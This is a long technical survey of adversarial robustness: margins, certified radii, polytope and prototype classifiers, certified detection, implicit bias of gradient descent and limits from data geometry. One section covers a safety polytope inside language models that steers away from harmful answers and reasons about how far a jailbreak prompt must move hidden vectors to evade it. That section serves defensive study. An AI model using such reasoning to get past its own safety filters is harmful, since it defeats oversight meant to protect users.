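g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ ≥ g(x) − ‖∇g(x)‖_q·‖δ‖_p

where ∇g(x) is the gradient, the vector of slopes at x, and the second step is Hölder's inequality. The score therefore stays positive for every change smaller than

g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖_q

The defender needs only the slope at x, rather than a bound on the slope everywhere, and the same network provides certificates for every norm. The score of a polytope classifier is a special case, in which the gradient at an outside point is the weight vector of the assigned face. The certificate is therefore that face's score divided by the dual norm of its weights, a lower bound on the distance an attacker must move to enter the polytope.

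For example, the single-feature score g(x) = x² − 1 gives a benign region from −1 to 1. At x = 3, the score is 8 and the slope is 6, so the certified radius is 1.33, while the true distance to the boundary is 2. At x = 0.5, inside the region, dividing the size of the score by the slope gives 0.75, but the boundary is only 0.5 away. The tangent plane gives a lower bound on the score but no upper bound, so the formula gives no guarantee for benign inputs. For a polytope, the distance from a point inside to the boundary is known exactly.

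Pfrommer and colleagues keep the score convex by using ReLU and allowing no negative weights between hidden layers. Weights applied directly to the input can have either sign, so the score can still fall when a feature increases. Monotonic malware detectors are guaranteed to resist additions of any size, whereas this certificate covers additions, removals and alterations up to a stated size.

For harder tasks, they first apply a simple transformation φ and compute g(φ(x)), which lets the benign region be non-convex. The certified radius is then divided by the Lipschitz constant of φ. They use φ(x) = (x − μ, |x − μ|), where μ is the average colour, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 2 for L1, √2 for L2 and 1 for L-infinity.

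They tested the design on four two-class tasks, adjusting each threshold so that both classes had equal accuracy. Raising all the scores by a constant would enlarge the radii of the certified class but mislabel more inputs from the other class.

In L1, the certified radii were similar to or better than those of every competing method on all four tasks. The largest gain was on Malimg, where the radii were about a hundred times those from randomized smoothing. Malimg is a collection of malware files converted to 512 × 512 images with one byte per pixel. Each byte is scaled to a value from 0 to 1, so an L1 radius of r means an attacker can overwrite any r bytes without changing the label. Computing a radius took 0.003 seconds per file, compared with about 112 seconds for smoothing.

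Pfrommer and colleagues call the malware result mainly illustrative. Reordering unrelated instructions leaves a program's behaviour intact but can change a huge number of bytes. The test also did not measure how hard it is to pass malware off as harmless software, because the task was to recognise one malware family, Allaple.A, among other malware.

The image tasks were to distinguish 3s from 8s, shirts from T-shirts, and cats from dogs. For L2 and L-infinity, the radii were comparable with those of methods built for these norms, but not the best. An L-infinity certificate divides by the sum of all the slopes, which grows with the number of pixels, while an L1 certificate divides by the largest slope.

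The loss of accuracy was clearest for cats and dogs. Without the transformation φ, the network labelled only 73.4% of its training images correctly. Yet Pfrommer and colleagues found that no cat image in the training set is a weighted average of the dog images, and they proved that when this is true, some convex network fits all the training images. They left finding such a network as an open problem.

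### Prototype classifiers

A prototype classifier stores a few example points per class and gives each input the label of the nearest one. Let d₁ be the distance from x to the nearest prototype of its own class and d₂ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. Moving x by r raises d₁ by at most r and lowers d₂ by at most r, so the label cannot change while r is below

(d₂ − d₁) / 2

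This quantity, the hypothesis margin, is already a distance in the input space and needs no further division. It is valid in whatever norm the classifier uses. With one prototype at (0, 0) and another at (4, 0), the L2 boundary is the line x1 = 2. The point (1, 0) is at distances 1 and 3 from the prototypes, so its hypothesis margin is (3 − 1)/2 = 1, which equals its distance to the boundary. The point (1, 3) is also 1 from the boundary, but its hypothesis margin is only (4.24 − 3.16)/2 = 0.54.

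In L2, the set of points nearest to a prototype is a convex polytope, with a flat face halfway to each neighbouring prototype. With one prototype per class, a defender can therefore compute the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary, as for any point inside a polytope.

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) summarise earlier results with such certificates in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*. A method from 2022 had the best certified accuracy of any deterministic method on MNIST at an L2 radius of 1.58, about six points above a prototype classifier from 2020. On CIFAR-10, the same work measured distance with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to approximate how different two images look to people. It reached 80.3% accuracy on unaltered images and 40.5% certified accuracy. These figures are not comparable with the L2 figures for LipNeXt, because LPIPS and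 L2 measure the attacker's budget differently.

Distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to what a photograph shows, so accurate prototype classifiers usually compare inputs after a neural network has transformed them. The hypothesis margin is then a distance between the network's outputs. Khan and colleagues prove that if this margin is ε and the network has a Lipschitz constant of L around the input, the certified radius in input space is ε/L. For example, a margin of 1 with L = 2 gives a certified radius of 0.5.

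Khan and colleagues' own network does not provide this guarantee. During training, they add Gaussian noise to the inputs and penalise the network when its output changes by more than L times the size of the noise. Random noise rarely points in the worst direction, so a network can pass this check and still have a much steeper slope somewhere. They therefore describe their robustness results as empirical. On MNIST, their model kept 52.9% accuracy under a strong gradient attack of size 0.20, while accuracy collapsed for all the models without the penalty.

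### Certified detection

A defender who can refuse to answer can use the Lipschitz bound to detect attacks. Suppose an attacker moves x by at most e and changes its label from y to j. At x, the score of j was no higher than that of y. If the difference between the two scores has a Lipschitz constant of L, the score of j can exceed that of y by at most L·e at the altered input. A detector that refuses every input whose top two scores differ by L·e or less therefore catches every successful attack of size e or less. This is the same as refusing inputs with a certified radius of e or less.

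For m = 2 and e = 0.5, the detector accepts the input if L = 2, since the threshold is 1. If L = 50, the threshold is 25 and the detector refuses the input. A loose bound thus makes the detector refuse harmless inputs, but it need not harm the classifier or its accuracy on accepted inputs.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues developed this approach for L2 attacks in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). With a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-10, the guarantee covers every successful attack within the budget, and they report that their detector raises fewer false alarms than the other certified detectors they compared it with.

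For ordinary networks, the global bound on the slope is so large that the detector would refuse almost everything. Zhang and colleagues replace it with an estimate of the slope near each input. The estimate can be too low, so the proof covers only attacks for which it is large enough. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, their detectors refused every successful attack in the tests, and between 62% and 82% of these refusals met the condition for a proof. These results do not guarantee the same protection against other attacks. A more cautious estimate increases the certified share but causes more false alarms and takes longer.

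The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the network's margins. For an ImageNet transformer and a budget of 0.1, the detector caught all the attacks while refusing 3.6% of unaltered images. For the CIFAR-10 network and a budget of 0.5, one of the detectors refused 93.6% of unaltered images. Adversarial training moved this network's boundary further from typical images and reduced the rate to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of the attacks.

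## When a large margin inside a network is not a large distance in the input

A gap between a network's output scores gives no information about evasion unless it is divided by a bound on the network's slope. Yet researchers use "margin" for at least four quantities, only one of which is the distance an attacker must move an input to evade the network.

- The score margin is the correct class's lead over the highest other score.
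- The hidden-layer margin is a distance between internal representations, the lists of numbers that a layer inside the network computes. It runs from an input's representation to the nearest one that would get another label.
- The normalised margin is the smallest score margin in the training set, divided by a power of ‖θ‖. Here θ is the parameter vector, which lists every weight and constant in the network.
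- The input margin is the distance an attacker has to move the input.

The first three can all favour the network that is easier to evade. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, compare two networks on a data set with d features and d training points. Point i has the value √d in feature i and zero everywhere else, and half the points are labelled positive. With d = 784, each point has one nonzero feature, equal to 28, and each class has 392 points.

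Both networks have one hidden neuron per feature. They add up the outputs of the neurons for positive points and subtract those for negative points. In the robust network, neuron j outputs max(0, x_j/14 − 1), which is 0 until the feature passes 14. In the fragile network, it outputs max(0, x_j/28), which is positive for any positive value. Both networks give every training point a score margin of 1.

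An attacker starting from a positive point can evade the fragile network by raising each of the 392 features of the negative class by 1/14. Each neuron then subtracts 1/392 from the score, but together they subtract 1, which brings the score to zero. This change has an L2 size of about 1.4, while the point has length 28. In the robust network, the same change leaves all of those neurons at zero, and no change with an L2 size below 14 flips the label.

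Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number does not change the network's output. In the table, each network is rescaled this way to maximise its normalised margin, and then both parameter vectors are scaled to the same length.

| Quantity | Robust network | Fragile network |
|---|---|---|
| Score margin | 1 | 28 |
| Distance to the last layer's boundary, measured in the hidden layer | 0.036 | 1.0 |
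| Normalised margin | 0.0006 | 0.018 |
| L2 input margin | at least 14 | 1.4 |

The fragile network does better than the robust network by a factor of 28 in the first three rows and worse by a factor of ten in the last row. The robust network needs a large constant in every neuron to create its thresholds. These constants lengthen the parameter vector, which lowers the normalised margin, but they also stop many small changes from adding up.

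### What gradient descent maximises

The normalised margin matters because ordinary training increases it even when the training objective doesn't include it. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved this for networks in which multiplying every parameter by a positive number c multiplies the scores by c^L. In a ReLU network without bias terms, L is the number of layers, so doubling all the parameters of a three-layer network makes its scores eight times larger. The normalised margin removes this effect of scale by dividing the smallest score margin by ‖θ‖^L, where θ is the vector of all the parameters.

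Their theorem needs two further assumptions. The loss must fall off exponentially as the score margin grows, as the usual classification losses do, and training must already have reached a loss so low that every training point has the right label. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases, and it approaches the normalised margin itself as training continues. The direction of θ approaches solutions of the first-order conditions, known as the KKT conditions, for the problem

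minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i·f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training point

This is the hard-margin SVM with all the network's parameters in place of w. In the SVM, the length we minimise is also the slope of the score, so a shorter w means a larger distance. In a network, ‖θ‖ only limits how steep the score can be, and two networks with parameter vectors of the same length can have very different slopes near the data.

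Lyu and Li note that the normalised margin is a lower bound on the L2 input margin for fully connected ReLU networks, and suggest that longer training may therefore improve robustness. They observed noticeable gains in L2 distance on both training and test images. On MNIST, the normalised margin of a convolutional network reached about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data with a constant step size, and about 0.0012 when the steps grew as the loss fell. But a higher lower bound does not guarantee a larger distance. In the table above, both lower bounds hold, yet the network with the higher bound has the smaller distance.

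### Data on which training gives fragile networks

The two-network example shows only that the objective can prefer a fragile network to a particular robust one. Vardi and colleagues also proved a result about every network that satisfies the KKT conditions, so it covers any network that gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) converges to.

The training points have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another. If no inner product between two different points exceeds c·d in absolute value, for a constant c below 1, some two-layer network labels every point correctly and can't be evaded by changes of size (1 − c)√d/4 or less. As in the example, each neuron responds to one training point and has a threshold that the other points don't reach.

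Training finds something else. Let n be the number of training points, s the smaller class's share of them and p the largest inner product between two different points, ignoring its sign. If n is at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), a single direction defeats the trained network at every training point. The direction is the sum of the positive points minus the sum of the negative ones, and the change has a size of the order of

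√(d / (s²n))

With balanced classes and n proportional to d, this stays constant as d grows, while the robust network's distance grows like √d.

The proof starts by showing that every training point ends up with a score margin of exactly 1. Suppose the attacker starts from a positive point and moves against the direction just described. The inputs to the neurons that raise the score can't increase, while the inputs to the neurons that lower it all increase. The first part of the move brings any of these score-lowering neurons that are still switched off to the threshold where they switch on. The second part raises the total output of the score-lowering neurons by at least 2, which takes the score from 1 to −1 or below.

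The attacker can compute this direction from the training data without seeing the network. The direction doesn't depend on the network's width or starting weights, so adding neurons or retraining from new starting weights doesn't help the defender. In experiments with random points in 100 to 1,000 dimensions, Vardi and colleagues found that the direction still worked when n was as large as d^1.5, far beyond the theorem's limit. At that size, at least 92% of the training points had score margins within 10% of the smallest. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons barely affected the size of the change.

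This theorem concerns training points, but an attacker usually starts from a new input. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended it to test points by assuming that the data form k clusters. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, and the number of training points can far exceed d. A network with one neuron per cluster labels almost all new points correctly, and evading it takes a change larger than √d/8. Gradient flow converges to a different network that is also accurate on new points, but a change of order √(d/(s²k)) flips its labels for almost all of them, where s is now the smaller class's share of the clusters. With about √d clusters and balanced classes, this change is of order d^(1/4), apart from logarithmic factors. For d = 10,000, ignoring constants, that is 10, compared with 100 for the network with one neuron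 per cluster.

Accuracy on ordinary test data does not reveal this weakness. The data set does not cause it either, since the clusters are far apart. When the clusters are tight, an attacker must move an input a distance of the order of √d to evade a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point. Frei and colleagues explain the trained network's weakness by comparing the network with a linear classifier whose weight vector is the signed sum of all the cluster centres. Such a classifier is sensitive to all k directions at once, and the trained network behaves similarly despite its nonlinear neurons. The robust network is sensitive to only one direction near any given point.

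A better optimiser couldn't avoid the problem here. The KKT conditions don't guarantee the largest normalised margin, but the network with the largest normalised margin satisfies them too. The theorems cover only two-layer ReLU networks and L2 changes, and they assume nearly perpendicular inputs, which raw images seldom are because their pixel values are never negative. The theorems refute the general claim that maximising a network's margin in parameter space makes it hard to evade, but they don't establish how much of the weakness of large image networks has this cause.

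### A different activation function

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replied that training can favour robust networks on the same kind of data if the designer replaces the ReLU. Their neuron outputs

max(0, w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1)

where p is now a power chosen by the designer. With p = 1, this is an ordinary ReLU neuron. For an input of length 1, the output equals the ReLU's output times cos^(p−1) of the angle between x and w. At an angle of 60 degrees and with p = 3, the neuron keeps only a quarter of its ReLU output, so neurons respond mainly to inputs that point in nearly their own direction.

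One analysis compares two classifiers on data with K clusters around perpendicular centres of length 1. The first has neurons that point along the average direction of each class. The second has a neuron for each centre and uses a power of at least 2. Both are accurate on new points when the clusters are tight enough, but an attacker can evade the first by moving a point about 1/√K, while evading the second takes about √2/2. For K = 100, these distances are 0.1 and 0.71. The centres are √2 apart, so 0.71 is half the distance between them, which is the best any classifier can do.

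Suppose K = 100, with 50 clusters per class, and an attacker starts at a positive centre. She lowers the input's component along every positive centre by 0.01 and raises it along every negative centre by 0.01, a change of size 0.1. The averaging classifier's score falls from 1 to 0. With p = 3, the neuron for the starting centre still outputs 0.99³ = 0.97, while the 50 opposing neurons each output 0.01³, for a total of 0.00005. The power suppresses small components, as the thresholds do in the robust network of Vardi and colleagues. The fragile network in their example shows that having a neuron for each centre isn't enough.

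In 2024, Min and Vidal conjectured that gradient flow from small random weights finds the averaging classifier when p = 1 and the robust one when p is at least 3 but not too large. They supported this with experiments and a partial analysis. When p is very large, nearly all neurons output almost nothing and training stalls. They also report that their activation made two-layer networks much more robust on real data sets. According to *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026), a later paper by Min and Vidal (2025) proves that gradient flow learns robust classifiers on clustered data of this kind.

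This result is evidence that a network's design can change which margin grows during training. It is not a general remedy, because to use it a defender has to know that the data form well-separated clusters and choose an activation that suits them.

### How fast training approaches the best input margin

Even where training heads for the most robust boundary, it may take too long to get there. Smorodinsky and colleagues studied about the smallest case possible, with one feature, a negative point at −1, a positive point at 1 and two ReLU neurons:

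f(x) = max(0, w_1·x + b_1) − max(0, w_2·x + b_2)

The best boundary is at 0, where the input margin is 1. Once the network classifies both points correctly and the loss is low enough, gradient flow converges to this boundary. Gradient descent with ordinary steps also converges to it, but for almost all starting weights the shortfall in the margin after t steps shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t).

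After enough steps, each neuron responds to just one of the two points, and the boundary lies at

(b_2 − b_1) / (w_1 − w_2)

The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights. The denominator grows only like ln(t), because the slope of the exponential loss shrinks as the scores rise. In simulations with a common random initialisation, the numerator settled at 1 or more in over 10% of the successful runs. With a numerator of 1 and steps of size 0.05, the margin is roughly 0.9 after a million steps, but reaching 0.99 takes more than 10^40 steps. If the constants b_1 and b_2 start at zero, the boundary begins in the best position and training first moves it away.

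Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitively slow and consider it highly improbable that larger networks would do better. Their own example is less worrying for a defender than the rate alone, since 90% of the best margin is usually enough. Still, the result shows that a defender may learn little about the deployed network from a proof about the limit of training, as Charles and colleagues had found for linear classifiers. Faster methods exist for linear models, including one that scales each step by the loss, but in a network such large steps can overshoot and switch neurons off permanently.

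### Training for distance in the input

A defender can instead put an estimate of the input margin into the loss. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, describe a method that Elsayed and co-authors introduced in 2018. It treats the scores as linear near the input and applies the distance formula for linear classifiers. For the correct class y and a rival class j, the estimated margin is

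(f_y(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖∇f_y(x) − ∇f_j(x)‖_q

and the loss adds a penalty whenever this falls below a target. The estimate is exact for a linear score. If the score is flat near x and drops steeply a little further away, the estimate is far too large. A gap of 1 with a slope of 0.1 gives an estimated distance of 10, even if the true boundary is only 0.3 away.

To save computation, the method also treats the denominator as a constant when it updates the weights. Training therefore doesn't reward flattening the score, but it does reward multiplying all the scores by ten, even though this moves no boundary.

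Ding and colleagues' max-margin adversarial training avoids this error by working at the boundary. For each correctly classified training input, it searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted label, then updates the weights to raise the correct class's score relative to its rival's at the altered input. If the score gap at that point rises from 0 to 0.2 and its slope is 4, the boundary moves about 0.05 further away. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't move the boundary, because the gap there is still zero. Ordinary adversarial training uses one perturbation size for all inputs, whereas this method in effect uses each input's own margin, up to the cap.

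Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART) also finds a nearby boundary point. Brooks and colleagues consider its formula for how the margin responds to the weights more accurate than the earlier approximations. It penalises small margins exponentially, because widening the margin of one input may narrow that of another. It ignores misclassified inputs, so it begins with a "burn-in" period of ordinary training.

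Brooks and colleagues added parts of DyART to the simple method one at a time to see which mattered. They trained VGG-16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with L-infinity changes of up to 8/255. They used two attacks: APGD-CE, which follows the slope of the usual training loss, and AutoAttack, which combines APGD-CE with three more attacks, including the gradient-free Square Attack. For each model, the table gives the version they selected for its accuracy under APGD-CE.

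| Training | Unaltered images | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Linearised margin | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| with burn-in | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| with burn-in and a heavily weighted exponential penalty | 83.60% | **49.26%** | 0.13% |
| with a searched boundary point | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| with a searched point and a smoothed boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
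| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | **33.24%** |

The best simple variant beats DyART by almost 16 percentage points when APGD-CE is the only attack. AutoAttack reduces that variant's accuracy to 0.13% and leaves DyART's almost unchanged. Brooks and colleagues conclude that burn-in and the exponential penalty improve robustness, but they do so only against APGD-CE, the weaker attack. Under AutoAttack, no simple variant is meaningfully better than ordinary training.

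They suspect that DyART does better because it calculates more accurately how the margin depends on the weights. Searching for the boundary point didn't help the simple method, which fits that explanation. However, the DyART model with the highest accuracy on unaltered images, 84.89%, fell to 0.01% accuracy under AutoAttack, so the training settings matter as much as the formula. The experiment covers just one network and one data set, and it left out the weight averaging and the ten million synthetic images that the original DyART training used.

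### Why a weak attack overstates the margin

In the test by Brooks and colleagues, nearly half of the images appeared to have an input margin above 8/255 when APGD-CE attacked the best simple variant, but AutoAttack found a successful change within that distance for almost all of them.

Large score margins can cause an attack to fail even when the boundary is very close. APGD-CE looks for input changes that increase the cross-entropy loss, whose slope shrinks roughly like e^(−m) when the correct class leads by m. A lead of 28 makes the slope smaller by a factor of about 10^12, and for a lead above about 100, 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. Since the linearised method rewards larger scores, this may be why its variants did so well under APGD-CE, but Brooks and colleagues did not test this explanation. A defender can check for the problem by dividing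 all the scores by a constant before the attack, which leaves the labels and input margins unchanged.

### When output gaps track input distance

Finding an input's margin by attack is too slow for a classifier that has to answer at once, but the score margin comes with every prediction. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé and co-authors (2024) asked when the score margin can replace the input margin. They call a network margin-consistent if ranking inputs by score margin gives the same order as ranking them by input margin.

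With this property, a defender can pick out every input within a given distance of the boundary by setting a threshold on the score margin. Without it, some input has a larger score margin but a smaller input margin than another. For any distance between their two input margins, a threshold that flags the vulnerable input also flags the safe one.

Consistency depends on how much the slope varies between inputs. Suppose one input has a score margin of 2 and its score falls by 2 per unit of distance, while another has a score margin of 3 and its score falls by 30 per unit. Their input margins are 1 and 0.1, so the second input has the larger score margin but the smaller input margin. If the average slope on the way to the boundary always lies between 2 and 3, an input margin is between a third and a half of the score margin. Two inputs are then ranked correctly whenever their score margins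 differ by a factor of more than 1.5.

Ngnawé and co-authors found a strong correlation between the two margins in most of the robustly trained networks they examined on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Where the correlation was too weak, they trained a separate function to predict the input margin from the network's internal features. Adversarial training plausibly helps because, unlike ordinary training, it penalises scores that change steeply around any training input, which makes the slopes more alike.

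The correlation between score margins and input margins does not certify that any particular input is robust, and the input margins are estimated from attacks. If large scores make an attack fail, the same inputs will show both large score margins and large measured distances, and the network will look more consistent than it is. The method also flags unaltered inputs that would be easy to attack, but it can miss inputs that have already been attacked. An attacker who is allowed a larger change than she needs to cross the boundary can push her input well past it, where the wrong class leads by a wide margin and the method does not flag the input.

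Khazem's "margin and consistency" training, which has a similar name but a different purpose, penalises score margins below 1 and changes in predictions when mild noise or blur is added to the image. On CIFAR-10, it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 87.6% to 91.1% on unaltered images and from 39.9% to 43.5% on images with common corruptions such as noise. Khazem did not test it against attacks, and he acknowledges that stable predictions under sampled noise do not imply a small slope in the worst direction.

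### A polytope inside a language model

In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) applied the idea behind the convex polytope machine to the internal representations of language models. While a language model processes a prompt, each layer computes a long vector of numbers. Their method, SaP ("Safety Polytope"), learns a polytope that encloses the vectors of safe text, without changing the model's weights. An additional trained layer first converts the vectors into features that are easier to separate with flat faces.

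SaP takes the CPM's approach of learning several linear faces together from labelled examples. Besides classifying vectors, it moves any that fall outside the polytope back towards the inside and lets the model continue from there, which steers the model away from a harmful answer.

Chen, As and Krause report that SaP made known attacks less likely to obtain harmful answers from several models, while preserving the models' performance on standard tasks. They also found that different faces responded to different kinds of harmful content, which makes the polytope easier to interpret than a single score.

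These are measurements against particular attacks, and the polytope's geometry doesn't make them a bound on the attacker's effort. Enclosing the safe class is the favourable design, as it is for a filter that encloses ordinary mail. But the attacker controls the vector only through her choice of words, which the model turns into a vector through many layers. With a polytope margin of 3 in the hidden layer, the vector has to move by at least 3, which might take rewriting the whole prompt or replacing one word.

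To convert that distance into a number of edits, a defender needs to know how far one edit can move the vector. With a margin of 3, an attacker must replace at least six words if each replacement moves the vector by at most 0.5, but one word may be enough if a replacement can move it by 40. The attention layers in these models have no general limit on how sharply their outputs can change with their inputs, and there are too many possible prompts to find the largest movement by trying them all. The distance also depends on the scale of the layer. Doubling all the layer's outputs and halving the weights applied to them doubles every distance in that layer without changing the model's answers.

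## Limits set by the data and by the attacker's real costs

A margin may give a deployed classifier little protection even when it is a true distance in the input space. New inputs may lie closer to the boundary than the training points did, and some edits move an input a large distance but take the attacker almost no effort.

### Margins on new inputs

Suppose two equally common classes are normally distributed along the direction that best separates them, with means of 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 each. The best boundary is at 0, and 2.3% of inputs fall on the wrong side of it. An attacker who can shift every input by 0.5 toward the other class raises the error to 15.9%, and one who can shift them by 1 raises it to 50%. More training data would not lower these figures, because the boundary is already in the best position.

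A small training set can easily miss the inputs near the boundary. Ten training points have an 18% chance of all lying on the correct side of the boundary and more than 0.5 from it. The defender would then measure a worst-case margin above 0.5, although 15.9% of new inputs have a smaller margin or lie on the wrong side. Likewise, an attacker with ten independent drafts has an 82% chance that at least one needs a shift of 0.5 or less.

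Learning theory can bound how far performance on new inputs falls short of the best possible. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, used the VC-dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with d features, it is d + 1. They counted an input as an error if any permitted change could make its label wrong, and proved that the dimension stays at d + 1 for attackers with a budget in L1, L2 or L-infinity. If D is this dimension, the number of training examples needed is at most

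C·(D·log(D/g) + log(1/p)) / g²

where C is a constant. With that many examples, the linear classifier with the fewest such errors on the training set has, with probability at least 1 − p, an error rate under attack within g of the best linear classifier's.

An attacker doesn't change the formula but can raise the best achievable error, as the rise from 2.3% to 15.9% shows. With 10,000 features and g = 0.01, the formula calls for more than a billion times C examples, though fewer may be enough. The theorem requires a symmetric set of changes, so it doesn't cover an attacker who can add content but not remove it. For other families of classifiers, Cullina and colleagues showed that an attacker can make the dimension arbitrarily larger or smaller.

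Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found a case where the attacker does make learning harder. Each class is a spherical normal distribution in d dimensions, and the classes are far enough apart that one training example is enough for an ordinary error of at most 1%. For ε up to a quarter, a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough to learn a classifier that resists L-infinity changes of size ε, and no learning algorithm can manage with fewer than about ε²√d/log d.

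The dual norm explains the growth with √d. Suppose there are 10,000 features, the class means are +1 and −1 in every feature, and the noise in each feature has a standard deviation of 5. The learner multiplies each training example by its label and uses the average as the weight vector. With one example, the weights are mostly noise. This noise largely cancels when the classifier adds up a new input's score, so the ordinary error is below 0.01%, but the noise doesn't cancel in the sum of absolute weights, which is the denominator of the L-infinity margin.

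| Training examples | Typical L-infinity margin of a new input |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.46 |
| 25 | 0.86 |
| unlimited | 1 |

An attack of size 0.5 defeats the one-example classifier on nearly every new input and the 25-example classifier on almost none, even though the two would have nearly the same ordinary test accuracy.

This result is compatible with the theorem of Cullina and colleagues. Their bound covers every distribution, including those where even ordinary learning needs about d examples, which is more than √d. Schmidt and colleagues chose a distribution where ordinary learning is unusually easy.

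The distribution of the data also matters. In a second model, where every feature is +1 or −1, linear classifiers again need many more examples to resist attack. But rounding each feature to the nearer value before classifying removes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. Pixels in MNIST are nearly all black or white, and Schmidt and colleagues found that adding such a threshold greatly reduced the number of training digits needed to resist attack. Success against L-infinity attacks on MNIST is therefore weak evidence of robustness on other data.

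In 2018, their adversarially trained network fitted the whole CIFAR-10 training set even under attack, but its accuracy under attack on new images was only 47%. It labelled about 87% of unaltered new images correctly, so it was mainly the margin that failed to carry over. Certified networks have since improved by training on generated images, which fits the view that a shortage of data is part of the problem. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly concludes that robust classifiers which generalise well are hard to learn and that the amount of training data matters a great deal.

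More training data doesn't always improve a robust model's accuracy on unaltered inputs. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) reports that additional data can improve it, worsen it, or worsen it before improving it. The paper also cites a proof that more data can widen the gap in accuracy between a robust model and an ordinary one.

All these results assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Kaya (2023), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning Methods in Realistic Adversarial Settings*, studied malware detectors trained on program behaviour recorded in sandboxes, the controlled environments where analysts run suspicious files. The detectors performed poorly on behaviour recorded on real machines, although nobody had altered the programs to evade them. A defender could have learned little about these inputs from a margin measured on sandbox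 data.

### The ceiling set by class separation

The data also limit how large a margin can be. If two points with opposite labels are 2r apart, a classifier that labels both correctly must switch labels somewhere on the line between them. Their margins then add up to at most 2r, so they can't both exceed r.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) calls a distribution r-separated if points of different classes are always at least 2r apart. It proves that some classifier then labels every point correctly, even after any change smaller than r. This classifier measures the distance from an input to the whole region each class occupies and chooses the nearest class. A change smaller than r leaves an input less than r from its own class and more than r from any other, so the label stays the same.

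To find the upper limit in practice, they measured L-infinity distances between images with different labels. The last column of the table gives half the smallest such distance between training images.

| Data set | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Ceiling on the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
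| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.11 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.05 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.09 |

The largest possible worst-case margin is above the usual attack size on all four datasets. Before measuring it, Yang and colleagues had to remove three of the 73,257 SVHN training images and a few from Restricted ImageNet, because they were very noisy or were duplicates with conflicting labels. A single duplicate with conflicting labels reduces this margin to zero, however far apart the other images are.

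They conclude that robustness and accuracy don't conflict on these data sets, and that robust networks lose accuracy because of how people train them. In their experiments, the most robust training methods had large gaps between training and test accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, narrowed the gap for two of these methods.

The existence proof doesn't provide a usable classifier, because it requires knowing the whole region each class occupies. A defender who has only training points can use them all as prototypes, but the guarantee is then the hypothesis margin, (d₂ − d₁)/2, where d₁ is the distance to the nearest point of the correct class and d₂ is the distance to the nearest point of another class. Separation keeps d₂ large but doesn't limit d₁. If a new digit is 0.75 from the nearest training image of its own class and 0.8 from the nearest one of another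 class, the guarantee is only 0.025. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples and not the underlying distributions, which may contain closer pairs from different classes.

### High-dimensional limits

Good separation may not help a classifier that makes even a few errors. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied two classes that lie on concentric spheres in n dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classes are 0.3 apart, and a boundary at radius 1.15 labels every point correctly with an L2 margin of 0.15. But for any classifier that labels a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest misclassified one is at most about

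Ψ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Ψ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The errors stay furthest from the other points when they form a single cap around a pole. In high dimensions, however, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator. A cap with only 1% of the surface begins about 2.33/√n above the equator, so it is close to almost everything.

With n = 10,000 and an error rate of 1%, the average distance is at most 0.023, far below the 0.15 that a perfect classifier attains. Raising the limit to 0.15 would require an error rate below 10⁻⁵⁰, and no ordinary test can distinguish an error rate that low from a higher but still excellent one.

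In 500 dimensions, Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million points and found no errors among 20 million new ones. An attack confined to the inner sphere still found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. They also trained a simpler network whose boundary is an ellipsoid, so they could check it exactly, and training on 50 million points made it perfect. When they started it from perfect settings and trained it to reduce the average loss, the loss fell, but errors appeared within 1,000 steps.

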